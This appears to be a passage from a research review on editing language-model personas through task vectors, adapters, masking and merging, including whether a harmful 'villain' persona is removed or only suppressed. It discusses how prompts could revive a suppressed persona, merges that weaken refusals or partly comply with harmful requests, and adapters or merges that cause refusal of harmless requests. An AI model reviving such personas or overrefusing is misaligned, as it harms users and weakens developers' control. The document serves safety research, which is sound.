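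*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, a 2023 study of models that handle images and text, gives another condition under which adding and subtracting task vectors works well, which is that each direction in the weights controls the model's behaviour on a separate set of inputs. Recognising cars and reading handwritten digits can meet this condition because they involve different pictures. A character can speak in any conversation, so it has no separate set of inputs, and subtracting its vector is likely to affect conversations in which it would never have appeared.

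### Adding and subtracting personality traits

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tested the method on the Big Five, five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which were already assistants, to imitate BIG5-CHAT dialogues, with a separate training run for the high and low level of each trait. This produced ten task vectors per model.

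To measure personality, they interviewed the models with a standard 44-item questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. They also had each model describe itself in 300 words and analysed the language it used.

Adding a single vector worked very well. Across 20 scaling coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0 for each of the ten vectors, the correlation between the coefficient and the trait's score was above 0.9. Agreeableness could range from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts individual neurons. Performance on general requests stayed stable. At a coefficient of 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it reach its goal. At 2, a strength beyond anything in its training, it called the reader a pawn to use and then discard.

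Subtracting a character's vector is the relevant test of whether the character can be suppressed. The table compares Llama's scores after adding each vector at full strength with its scores after subtracting it.

| Change to the model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-trait vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
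| None | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Low-trait vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait and subtracting a low-trait vector raised it. Their figures support only the first claim. After they subtracted a low-trait vector, all five scores were below the unmodified model's. For example, subtracting the disagreeable character lowered agreeableness from 4.24 to 3.60.

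The second claim holds only when the two subtractions are compared with each other. Subtracting the low-trait vector always left a score 0.45 to 1.40 points higher than subtracting the high-trait one. The sign of the trait therefore had an effect, but a much smaller one than in addition, where the high and low vectors produced scores 2.18 to 3.36 points apart. Something else lowered all the scores, whichever vector was subtracted.

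### What opposite characters have in common

After subtraction, the models' answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". Sun and colleagues think this happened because all ten vectors came from training on conversations full of emotional expression, so subtracting any of them also subtracts some of the model's general ability to converse, along with the trait.

They support this with the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The similarities among the ten vectors were above 0.3. A simple model shows how this would produce the scores in the table:

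high-trait vector = shared part + trait part

low-trait vector = shared part − trait part

Subtracting the first vector removes the shared part and the trait. Subtracting the second removes the shared part but adds the trait. If the shared part raises the scores on its own, the first subtraction should lower them a lot, and the second should lower them less or raise them slightly, depending on which part is stronger. If the vectors have equal length and their shared and trait parts are perpendicular, a similarity of 0.3 means the shared part makes up 65 percent of each vector's squared length.

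It is less clear that the subtraction removed the ability to converse. A disclaimer about feelings is a coherent reply that assistants often give. The dialogues had trained an assistant to talk about itself as a person with moods and habits. Subtracting the effect of that training would make it insist more strongly that it is an AI, and such answers would probably score low on enthusiasm, warmth and worry alike. The second-order term could also lower the scores in both cases, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

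*Stage two*, another page from the Qwen adapter project, provides more direct evidence of a shared part. After the first round of training, each of the 134 models wrote transcripts of itself in character, and a new adapter was trained to imitate them. About 15 percent of the average new adapter's squared length lay along a single direction common to all of them. Adding a large multiple of this direction to the original model raised the share of its replies that were first-person answers in character from zero to 46 percent. Subtracting it produced more lists and more advice addressed to "you". Reversing the signs of half the adapters before mixing them mostly cancelled the common part, and the resulting mixture had almost no effect on the style.

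Most of this common direction came from the training method. Five more adapters, trained on transcripts of an assistant with no distinctive personality, were still 78 percent as similar to the common direction as the character adapters were. Subtracting any of the character adapters would therefore remove some of the habit of speaking in the first person.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found the same problem when it repeated the toxicity experiment on a larger model, Llama 2 7B. Plain negation did not effectively reduce toxicity. The researchers blamed a component that the toxic vector shared with vectors for other tasks, so they could not remove the toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge. They compared the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated models, trained on material such as physics books, novels and instructions, and removed the shared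 component. Subtracting only the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

For a personality trait, a developer could more simply subtract the low-trait vector from the high-trait one. In the simple model above, the shared part cancels, much as the commenting style did in *DExperts*, leaving twice the trait part.

### Adapters that work in reverse

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues (2026) had much more success with negation. They trained adapters on six assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each of the Big Five traits, they trained one adapter to amplify it and another to suppress it. They also trained a control adapter on instructions not to vary any of the traits.

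They adapted a recipe called Open Character Training, which has two stages:

1. A short first-person constitution describes the character, for example as high in extraversion and unchanged in other traits. A larger teacher model writes pairs of replies to the same request, and preference training makes the reply that fits the character more likely and the other one less likely.
2. The model writes reflections on itself and conversations with itself in character, then learns to imitate them.

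In the original recipe, the rejected reply in each pair came from the model being trained. Baines and colleagues had the teacher write both replies. They found that this gave a cleaner direction in the weights, reduced unwanted changes to other traits, and helped the amplifiers and suppressors move a trait in opposite directions.

According to a judge model, each of the ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B changed its own trait more than any other. The adapters caused little or no loss of ability. Across the six models, the strength of a trait rose or fell fairly steadily with the scaling coefficient. Negative coefficients reversed the adapters' effects, so amplifiers suppressed their traits and suppressors amplified them.

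The clearest demonstration used Gemma-3-27B, which earlier research had found to produce frustrated replies when it can't solve a problem. One reply contained a claim that the puzzle was flawed and a plea for help in capital letters. Baines and colleagues gave the model impossible problems over eight turns of conversation, and a judge model scored the frustration in its replies. The neuroticism amplifier increased frustration and the suppressor reduced it. Inverting either one had an effect similar to using the other.

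This is a better test of character than the questionnaire in Sun and colleagues' study because it measures how the model behaves in a difficult situation rather than how it describes its feelings. But it covers only one trait in one model. The control adapter also changed Gemma's behaviour, so part of each adapter's effect came from the training recipe. Inverting an amplifier reverses that part, while training a suppressor doesn't, so the two methods shouldn't give exactly the same results.

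The choice between imitation and preference training may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Let g_high be the change in weights that would make high-trait replies more likely, and g_low the change that would do the same for low-trait replies. After one small training step on each, the adapters are proportional to these changes:

| Training method | High-trait adapter | Low-trait adapter |
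|---|---|---|
| Imitation | g_high | g_low |
| Preference between opposite replies | g_high − g_low | g_low − g_high |

Imitation training gives both adapters whatever the two kinds of reply have in common. Preference training on the same pairs cancels that common part, so the adapters are at first exact negatives of each other. After many steps they would no longer be exact opposites, because each step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed.

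*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* tests this idea with a version of the same recipe in which the rejected reply comes from a character with the opposite trait. Its 134 traits come from adjectives such as "systematic" and "withdrawn". The table gives the average cosine similarity between adapters for traits in the same Big Five group.

| Training stage | Traits at the same end of the scale | Traits at opposite ends |
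|---|---|---|
| Preference training on contrasting pairs | +0.245 | −0.081 |
| Imitation of the model's own transcripts | +0.191 | +0.123 |

Adapters for opposite traits had a slightly negative similarity after preference training but were alike after imitation training. Baines and colleagues also found a negative similarity between every amplifier and its matching suppressor, even though their recipe includes an imitation stage. By contrast, Sun and colleagues' imitation-trained vectors had similarities above 0.3.

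The explanation is plausible, but no one has isolated the training method as the cause. The two studies also used different training data and different measures of personality. A direct test would be to train one set of adapters by imitation and another by preference on the same opposite replies, then subtract each from the same assistant and evaluate the results in the same way.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) also trained a single adapter that works in both directions, using pairs of contrasting personas to change how a model answers moral questions. In one example, the model refused to play a dishonest character when prompted to, but it gave opposite answers when the adapter's coefficient was set to +1 and −1. This adapter transforms activations, but it supports the same conclusion that a developer who wants to subtract a character should train it against its opposite from the start.

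Changing the weights can also reduce a trait for longer than a system prompt does. Baines and colleagues compared several ways of reducing Llama's openness over 15 turns. With a system prompt, openness fell at first but then drifted back toward its usual level, while with the adapter it stayed low throughout. They tested each method in only 20 conversations, and the users did not try to bring the trait back.

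### How much of the character is in the vector?

A well-trained adapter can reverse a trait, but this doesn't show that the adapter contains the character. Sun and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned toward a trait with the original model given a prompt describing that trait. The cosine similarity between their activations was above 0.90 at every layer. They conclude that the vectors mostly draw out features that the original model already has.

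The size of the adapters supports this. Baines and colleagues normally used rank-64 adapters, but the traits remained strong at rank 1. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 change consists of two lists of 4,096 numbers. That seems far too little to hold everything a model needs to write as an anxious or hostile person, but it could be enough to make such writing more or less likely.

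If so, subtracting the vector applies fine-tuning's shift toward a character in reverse, but leaves what the model learned about that character in pre-training. Suppose a villain has a 2 percent share of the original model's mixture of personas and fine-tuning raises it to 50 percent. The villain's odds rise from 1 to 49 to even, a factor of 49. A perfect reversal would divide the original odds by 49, to 1 to 2,401. The villain would still have a share of about 0.04 percent, so it would be suppressed but not removed. A larger coefficient would reduce the share further but also increase the second-order term.

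### Isolating a persona by masking weights

Another approach is to keep the weights that a wanted persona uses and switch off the rest. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this without training in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They ran a model on a small set of examples of the persona and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the average strength of its input. For each unit in a layer, they kept the highest-scoring weights and set the others to zero. A second version chose weights by how differently the model responded to two opposite personas.

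The masks produced a persona more strongly than a prompt but less strongly than fine-tuning. On questions about seeking power, Llama-2-13B matched the intended persona in 41.0 percent of cases with a prompt, 56.5 percent with the best mask and 64.0 percent after fine-tuning. For seeking wealth, the figures were 44.0, 66.0 and 71.0 percent.

Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU fell only slightly, from 37.8 percent to 36.9 or 36.2, depending on the masking method. But the test offers four choices per question, so guessing would score 25 percent. The model started only 12.8 points above that, so its score had little room to fall.

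These subnetworks keep nearly all the same weights, even for opposite traits. Ye and colleagues made masks for the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which combine four pairs of opposite traits. For each pair, the masks for the two sides differed on average in only 0.75 to 1.34 percent of their entries. The best method produced the intended type in 75 percent of cases, and some attempts to switch between similar types failed.

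The masked weights also remain in storage. In one test, Ye and colleagues masked Llama-3-8B so that its type changed from its usual ENFJ to INFP. They then restored the weights of one component in an early layer and left the rest of the mask in place. The model went back to giving mostly judging (J) answers on the judging-perceiving scale. It had given 15 perceiving (P) answers and 4 judging answers before the restoration, and it gave 6 perceiving and 13 judging answers afterward.

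## What happens when the weight changes of several characters are combined?

A character such as a good tutor might be patient, careful and talkative without being anxious. A developer who already has a task vector for each trait can try adding the vectors to one model instead of training it on the whole combination. Combining two traits this way works fairly well, but combining five is much harder to control. The same arithmetic can add a complete assistant persona to a model that lacks one.

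### Adding task vectors

The simplest merge is a weighted sum:

new weights = original weights + s₁ × vector 1 + s₂ × vector 2 + …

Each vector can have its own scaling coefficient. Two vectors reinforce each other where they change a weight in the same direction and partly cancel where they change it in opposite directions. This cancellation may weaken both traits.

Testing the vectors separately doesn't fully predict what their sum will do. For one possible next token, the approximation used for a single vector becomes

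z ≈ z(0) + s₁ × a₁ + s₂ × a₂ + s₁² × c₁ + s₂² × c₂ + s₁ × s₂ × d

A developer can estimate every number except d by adding one vector at a time. The number d describes how the two changes act together, so it has no effect until both are present. Each pair of vectors has one such term, so five vectors have ten.

The guarantee for averaged models in Song and Zheng's survey doesn't help much here. It compares the merged model's prediction errors with the average of the two original models' errors on the same text. If the cheerful model predicts the gloomy character's words badly and the gloomy model predicts them well, the merged model could be mediocre at both characters and still satisfy the guarantee.

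### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, tried to reduce the cancellation between vectors. They noticed that most of the changes in a task vector hardly matter. Keeping only the largest 20 percent of a vector's entries and setting the rest to zero gave about the same performance as keeping them all. When a developer merges several vectors, however, the unimportant entries of one can dilute or cancel the important entries of another. Their method has three steps:

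1. Trim each vector by keeping its largest entries and setting the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and elect the sign of the total.
3. Average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign.

This example merges a cheerful and a careful character in a model with four weights, keeping the two largest entries of each vector. The numbers are in units of 0.0001.

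| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful vector | 8 | 1 | −6 | 1 |
| Careful vector | −4 | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| Plain sum | 4 | 2 | −8 | 8 |
| Cheerful vector, trimmed | 8 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Careful vector, trimmed | −4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Elected sign | + | none | − | + |
| TIES result | 8 | 0 | −6 | 7 |

In the plain sum, the careful vector's −4 halves the cheerful vector's change to weight 1. TIES discards the −4 and keeps the cheerful vector's change at full size. This protects the character with the larger change, but if weight 1 was important for being careful, the merged model loses some of that trait.

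Merging with TIES on T5-Large, an early Google language model, gave an average score of 76.9 across several language tasks, compared with 73.3 for plain addition. Separate models, each fine-tuned for one task, averaged 88.8, about 12 points higher than TIES.

Yadav and colleagues also found that sign conflicts become more common as the number of vectors grows. This would happen even if the vectors were unrelated. Two unrelated vectors have opposite signs at about half of the weights, and five all have the same sign at only about 6 percent.

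Chance is therefore the right comparison for reports of severe conflict. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared two task vectors for the same maths model, one from imitating example solutions and the other from reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The vectors had opposite signs at 45 percent of the weights, slightly less than the 50 percent expected by chance. Keeping only the largest tenth of each vector reduced the conflicts to 7.1 percent of the entries left in the reinforcement learning vector. But two unrelated sets of large entries would give about 5 percent, because only a tenth of the entries would fall on the same weights and half of those would conflict. Trimming seems to have reduced the conflict mainly by making the vectors overlap less.

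### DARE

DARE ("drop and rescale"), from Yu, Yu and colleagues' *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), reduces the overlap by setting each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p. It then divides the remaining entries by 1 − p.

If p = 0.5 and the random draw drops the second and third entries of the cheerful vector (8, 1, −6, 1), the other two double, which gives (16, 0, 0, 2). Over many draws, the first entry is 16 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 8. The same holds for every entry, so the average effect on a layer's output is also unchanged.

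A developer uses only one random draw, which can differ greatly from the average, so the evidence that DARE works is mainly experimental. Yu and colleagues could drop 90 percent of the weight changes, and sometimes 99 percent, without much effect on performance, and larger models tolerated higher drop rates. Without the rescaling, dropping even 30 or 40 percent made the results noticeably worse.

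DARE works only when the changes are small. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moved each weight by less than 0.002, but continued pre-training, which trains a model on a large amount of new text, could move weights by around 0.03. Yu and colleagues found that DARE was not feasible for changes that large.

### Five traits in one model

Sun and colleagues tested all of these methods on their Big Five vectors. For each trait they chose either the high or the low vector, which gives 32 possible personalities. They merged the five chosen vectors into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all with the same scaling coefficient. The model became worse at following instructions once the five coefficients added up to more than 2, so they stopped at 0.4 per vector. Using four coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4 for each personality gave 128 models.

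They then calculated the correlation between the intended and measured levels of each trait. The table gives the average correlation over the five traits, for the interview questionnaire and for the language the models used to describe themselves.

| Method | Questionnaire | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the traits | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Adjusting individual neurons | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Addition | 0.58 | 0.18 |
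| Addition with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The correlation between intended level and questionnaire score was above 0.9 with a single vector but only 0.58 when five were combined by plain addition, so the intended level explained about a third of the variation in scores. With a prompt, it explained about 70 percent.

Prompting may have an advantage on the questionnaire because the prompt consists of adjectives for the traits the questions cover, so a model can score well by matching its answers to the description it has just read. Having the model write about itself is a less direct test, and addition with DARE did very slightly better than prompting on it. Addition was better on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, while prompting was far better on extraversion (0.54 against 0.32). Even the best average language correlation explains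 only about 9 percent of the variation, so none of these methods gave close control over how the models wrote.

The drop in correlation from 0.9 to 0.58 probably overstates how much the vectors interfere. The single-vector test used coefficients up to 2, five times the maximum in the merged models. A weaker change is harder to detect among random differences between answers, so the correlation would probably have fallen even if the vectors had not interacted.

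Some of the difficulty seems to come from the conversational style the vectors share. Suppose any two of the five have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the low end of what Sun and colleagues measured, and that all of this similarity comes from the shared style. In each vector, the shared part is then about 0.55 times as long as the whole vector, and the part specific to the trait is about 0.84 times as long. At a coefficient of 0.4, the five shared parts add up to 5 × 0.4 × 0.55 = 1.1, while each trait's own part contributes 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.33. The merged model would move more than three times as far toward the shared conversational style as toward any one trait.

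The reason DARE helped is less clear. Sun and colleagues suggest that it reduces interference, since at their drop rate of 0.5, any two vectors both change only a quarter of the weights. But DARE leaves the sum unchanged on average, so the part the vectors share should be just as strong as before. Sun and colleagues also tuned the merging settings, which could explain some of the improvement.

### How independent are the traits?

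*Persona Cartography* reports more encouraging results from adapters trained on opposite replies. In one test, Baines and colleagues combined an adapter that suppresses conscientiousness with one that amplifies extraversion. The combined model was about as conscientious as with the first adapter alone and about as extraverted as with the second alone. When they varied the strengths of an openness adapter and a neuroticism adapter together, each trait depended mostly on the strength of its own adapter. The other traits also shifted, in ways that were harder to predict from the adapters' separate effects.

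Combining adapters is useful when one trait has an unwanted side effect that another can offset. For example, amplifying agreeableness made Llama refuse more harmless requests. Adding conscientiousness reduced these refusals while keeping some protection against adversarial prompts.

Combining more adapters could lower a model's MMLU score. Baines and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B five adapters at once, one for each trait, with random strengths. The score usually dropped little up to a total strength of about 2. Beyond that, losses became much more likely, though they depended on which adapters were involved. Larger models seemed to tolerate stronger changes.

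Sun and colleagues found the same limit of 2 with a version of the same model, but this is probably a coincidence, because the two studies trained their models differently and a coefficient of 1 stands for a different amount of change in each. The total also can't fully explain the damage, because Sun and colleagues could add a single vector at a strength of 2 without harming the model's ability to follow instructions. Five different vectors at 0.5 each would move the weights less than that single vector does if their similarities were near 0.3. Interactions between vectors may therefore do more damage than the size of the change.

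*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* gives a stronger reason to doubt that traits combine independently. Across ten mixtures of five trait directions in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the combined effect typically differed from the sum of the separate effects by 53 percent of that sum. If the separate effects added up to a 2-point change, for example, the actual change would typically be about 1 point off. The 53 percent difference was 2.5 times the error expected from inconsistency in the judge model's ratings.

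These findings are compatible with the effects of the weight changes adding approximately. The clearest examples in *Persona Cartography* combine two adapters and measure the traits those adapters target, while the Qwen mixtures used five directions and a smaller model. A developer could probably set two traits approximately by choosing two coefficients, but with five would have to measure the result and adjust it.

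Making the vectors is also becoming a separate research problem from merging them. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) aims to obtain trait vectors without fine-tuning, and one of its requirements is that adding two of them should strengthen both traits.

### Changing a character's personality

Sun and colleagues also combined trait vectors with character vectors, which they made by fine-tuning Llama to write as historical and fictional figures. They used a strength of 0.6 for the character vector and 1.4 for the trait vector. The Beethoven model originally scored 2.4 out of 5 for extraversion, and its interview answers described Beethoven as shy and isolated as a child. After they added the high-extraversion vector, the model scored 3.9, and its answers described him as a genius who was not shy.

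The new Beethoven is recognisably the same composer with a different temperament. But the example also shows that a trait vector can overwrite parts of a character. The real Beethoven was isolated, and a developer who wanted an outgoing Beethoven might still want him to remember that.

Trait vectors trained on English dialogues also worked in Korean and Chinese versions of Llama, but the effect was lopsided. In the Korean model, the high-extraversion vector raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44, while the low-extraversion vector lowered it only to 3.00.

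### The chat vector

The vectors described so far adjust a model that is already an assistant. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the same method in *Chat Vector* to add the assistant itself. Their chat vector is the task vector that turns Llama 2's base model into its chat version.

They added the chat vector to the weights of a copy of the base model that had been trained further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text. They wanted to combine the new knowledge of Chinese with the assistant's manner and refusals, without repeating the expensive preference training in Chinese.

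The chat vector combines weights in the way that emulated fine-tuning combines predictions. Under the approximation that Ichinose and colleagues used, the two methods should have similar effects when the weight changes are small. The chat vector needs only one model at run time but, like any task vector, works only between models with a common origin.

Huang and colleagues tested several versions of the 13-billion-parameter model on 200 prompts in each of seven areas of safety. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies in the four areas with the largest differences.

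| Model | Insults | Unfairness | Crime | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model, fine-tuned on 80,000 Chinese answers | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| Chinese model plus chat vector | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuned Chinese model plus chat vector | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Chat model, then trained and fine-tuned in Chinese | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 |

The chat vector made the Chinese model much safer, and it worked best when combined with fine-tuning. Adding the chat vector after the Chinese training gave better results than training the chat model in Chinese, probably because that training removed some of the original persona. In one conversation, the chat model retrained in Chinese failed to recall a phrase the user had asked it to remember, while the fine-tuned model with the chat vector recalled it.

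The vector also carried over a habit that nobody wanted, which was answering in English. Huang and colleagues tested this most clearly on a different Chinese version of Llama 2:

| Model | Unsafe replies about insults | Safety replies in Chinese | Reply quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model plus full chat vector | 2.5 | 20.9 | 7.07 |
| Chinese model plus half the chat vector | 47.5 | 99.9 | 4.61 |
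| Fine-tuned model plus full chat vector | 2.0 | 48.1 | 7.86 |
| Fine-tuned model plus half the chat vector | 1.5 | 100 | 7.89 |

The first two columns of figures are percentages. Halving the vector fixed the language but removed most of the assistant behavior, unless fine-tuning had already taught the model to answer requests in Chinese, in which case half the vector was enough. The fine-tuned model was fairly safe even without the vector (5 percent of its replies about insults were unsafe), so the last row doesn't show that half a chat vector can supply a safe persona.

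Later work uses the same subtraction for other kinds of training. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) takes the weight change produced by reasoning training and adds it to a Japanese model. *GIFT* (2026) describes two methods from 2025 that transfer such changes from one version of a model to the next, for example from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. A developer might be able to keep a persona through an upgrade this way.

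### Traits on a partly formed assistant

Baines and colleagues tested whether their trait adapters depend on the assistant persona by applying them to base models with only a fraction of the chat vector added. They had trained the adapters on the finished assistant, but the adapters still worked with a quarter of the vector. Below that, the results got worse. The adapters may have stopped working, or the models may have been too close to the base model to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire properly.

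The result suggests that a trait adapter can work without a fully formed assistant, which helps a developer who wants to reuse an adapter on a related model. It could also mean that the adapter changes the traits of other characters the model writes, including residual personas. A questionnaire can't establish that, because even a model with a quarter of the chat vector may answer mostly as an assistant would.

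### Whether a safe persona survives merging

A developer who merges an assistant with models for other skills or characters usually wants to keep the assistant's refusals. The evidence on whether merging preserves them is mixed. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites studies in which merging improved safety. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that one misaligned model can make a merge of otherwise aligned models unsafe.

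Choudhary and colleagues' own experiment shows that a merged model can seem safe on one measure while losing something important. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google assistant. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse adversarial prompts. They merged the two with equal weight. All figures are percentages.

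| Model | Harm grades correct | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Average of the two | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All the merged models still refused harmful requests, but they almost completely lost the ability to judge degrees of harm. They scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing randomly among four grades, so they were probably refusing or replying with something other than a grade. They also refused 19 to 27 percent of harmless requests, compared with 7 percent for the original assistant.

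The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, not opposed, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. They differed mainly in size. The refusing model was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, and the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. TIES made this imbalance worse because it favours larger entries when signs conflict. It chose the refusal vector's sign in 73.5 percent of conflicts.

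To test this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on only 9,000 examples. Merging with TIES and DARE then produced correct grades 20 percent of the time, the most of any merge, but the merged model refused only 29 percent of adversarial prompts. The other methods still preserved most of the refusals but few of the correct grades. The size of the vectors therefore affects which behaviour survives, but making the training sets equal did not produce a model with both behaviours.

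A developer merging a bold character with a subtle one could run into the same problem if the bold character's vector is longer, since it may dominate even when the two don't conflict. Yuan and colleagues studied a more extreme case, in which one vector was about 30 times as long as the other and both TIES and DARE performed poorly. They trimmed the vectors and searched for a separate scaling coefficient for each, using a small set of questions without answers. This matched or exceeded methods that train both abilities together, with about 3 percent of the computation. They measured mathematical reasoning, so we don't know whether the same search would balance two characters.

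Merging can also produce a model that partly complies with harmful requests. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a few cases in which a model merged in the ordinary way started to refuse a harmful request and then gave general strategies or part of a procedure. A count of replies that open with a refusal would count these failures as refusals.

Several methods try to protect the safe persona during a merge. *EnchTable* (2025) obtains a safety vector by fine-tuning a separate model on harmful data, scales the vector to limit interference with other skills, and merges it into models trained for other tasks. *When Skills Meet Safety* changes the skill vectors before merging. It compares the assistant with a copy that can no longer refuse, estimates from this comparison which directions in the weights support refusal, and removes the parts of each skill vector that lie along those directions. According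 to the same paper, researchers had mostly tested earlier protective methods with fixed prompts on a narrow range of models or skills.

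## Has the unwanted character been removed, or only made less likely?

A model that never behaves like the unwanted character in testing may still be able to produce it without new training, in which case the character has been suppressed rather than removed.

In an earlier example, a perfect negation left a villain with odds of 1 to 2,401. A developer who tested that model in 1,000 conversations would have about a two-thirds chance of never seeing the villain, but it would appear about 400 times in a million conversations. A prompt could also bring it back. On the persona selection account, ten sentences that are each 2.2 times as probable in a conversation with the villain as in one without it would multiply its odds by about 2,650, to roughly even. If the villain had been removed, its probability would be zero, and a prompt could not raise it this way.

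### Why decoding methods can only suppress

Decoding methods leave the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of them can run a proxy-tuned model without the small models' offset. Even when the offset is applied, it only multiplies each token's probability by a positive factor, so no token becomes impossible. A plausibility constraint can set a token's probability to zero, but only at that step.

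Suppression may be enough for a developer who keeps the weights private and applies the correction to every request, because users can then influence the model only through prompts. It offers little protection once anyone can download the weights.

Editing the weights could in principle remove a character, since the edited model replaces the uncorrected one. But a low rate of villainous answers doesn't show that the character is gone, because the model might still produce it if pushed harder. The developer has to test for this.

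### Measuring whether a character is gone

A character can seem to have disappeared, judging by a questionnaire, when only the model's way of answering has changed. This may have happened when Sun and colleagues' models began to deny having feelings.

Multiple-choice tests of knowledge have a similar weakness. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods of unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour. In one example, two unlearned models changed their answer to a question about viruses from the correct B to D, so both would count as having forgotten the answer. But when the models answered in their own words, one repeated the fragment "@nate" and the other wrote an ungrammatical sentence that didn't address the question. A villain could similarly seem to have been removed because the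 model can no longer write properly as any character.

A judge, usually another language model, has to score free-form answers, and the choice of judge affects the figures. Fan, Wang and colleagues scored the same answers with three automatic judges. The original model showed the hazardous knowledge in 70, 72 or 62 percent of its answers, depending on the judge. For one unlearning method, the figures were 38, 40 and 31 percent. The judges mostly agreed on which methods worked better, so a single judge's comparisons between methods are more reliable than its percentages.

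Nadaf had a judge model score answers for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate depended heavily on how often the judge gave one particular score. Averaging over questions gave a misalignment rate of 27.7 percent, while pooling the same answers gave 23.0 percent.

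The coherence requirement stops gibberish from counting as misalignment, but it can also make a broken model look safe. When Nadaf pushed the model toward a reckless persona, misaligned answers reached 45.4 percent. A stronger push reduced the measured rate to about 5 percent, because about 95 percent of the answers were incoherent. Of the coherent answers, 87 percent were misaligned.

Researchers also need a control that goes through the same procedure without the intended change. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B apologised for a correct answer after a user wrongly objected to it. Their supposedly neutral control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the adapter that amplified agreeableness, so much of the agreeableness adapter's apparent effect on apologies may have come from the training procedure.

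If subtracting a villain's vector reduces bad behaviour, a developer should also try subtracting a control adapter and a random vector of the same length. The control adapter helps check whether the improvement came from reversing the training recipe, and the random vector helps check whether it came from disturbing the weights in general.

### Trying to edit out a reckless persona

In July 2026, Nadaf tested whether editing the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open assistant, can remove a persona. To find the persona in the activations, Nadaf first had the model write an answer under a neutral prompt, then read that answer twice under different system prompts. One described the writer as giving dangerously reckless guidance, and the other described a carefully cautious writer. Because the answer was identical each time, the difference in activations mainly reflected the prompt's description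 of the writer.

Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, keeping four directions for each subject. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Writing style could explain some of the overlap, but about 82 percent of the shared persona directions lay outside a comparable set of style directions.

Adding the persona directions to the unmodified assistant's activations produced the 45.4 percent misalignment described above, while a random direction of the same size produced none. The reckless character was therefore a residual persona, present before any harmful fine-tuning.

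To measure the effect of the weight edits, Nadaf used a margin between two prepared answers to each question:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

When the margin rises by 1, the ratio of the misaligned answer's probability to the aligned answer's grows by a factor of about 2.7. The margin can detect small changes, but it doesn't show how often the model would write either answer. Nadaf did not have the edited models generate text for a judge to score.

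To test whether being misaligned can be separated from being able to write a villain's lines, Nadaf found a direction for each, removed from the misalignment direction whatever it shared with villain-writing, and deleted the remainder from six weight matrices of the original assistant. A selective edit should have lowered the misalignment margin much more than a similar margin for writing as a bad character, but the misalignment margin fell by 0.23 and the villain-writing margin by 0.46. The difference could be due to chance, so the experiment gave no evidence that the two can be separated, though it was too small to rule out that they can.

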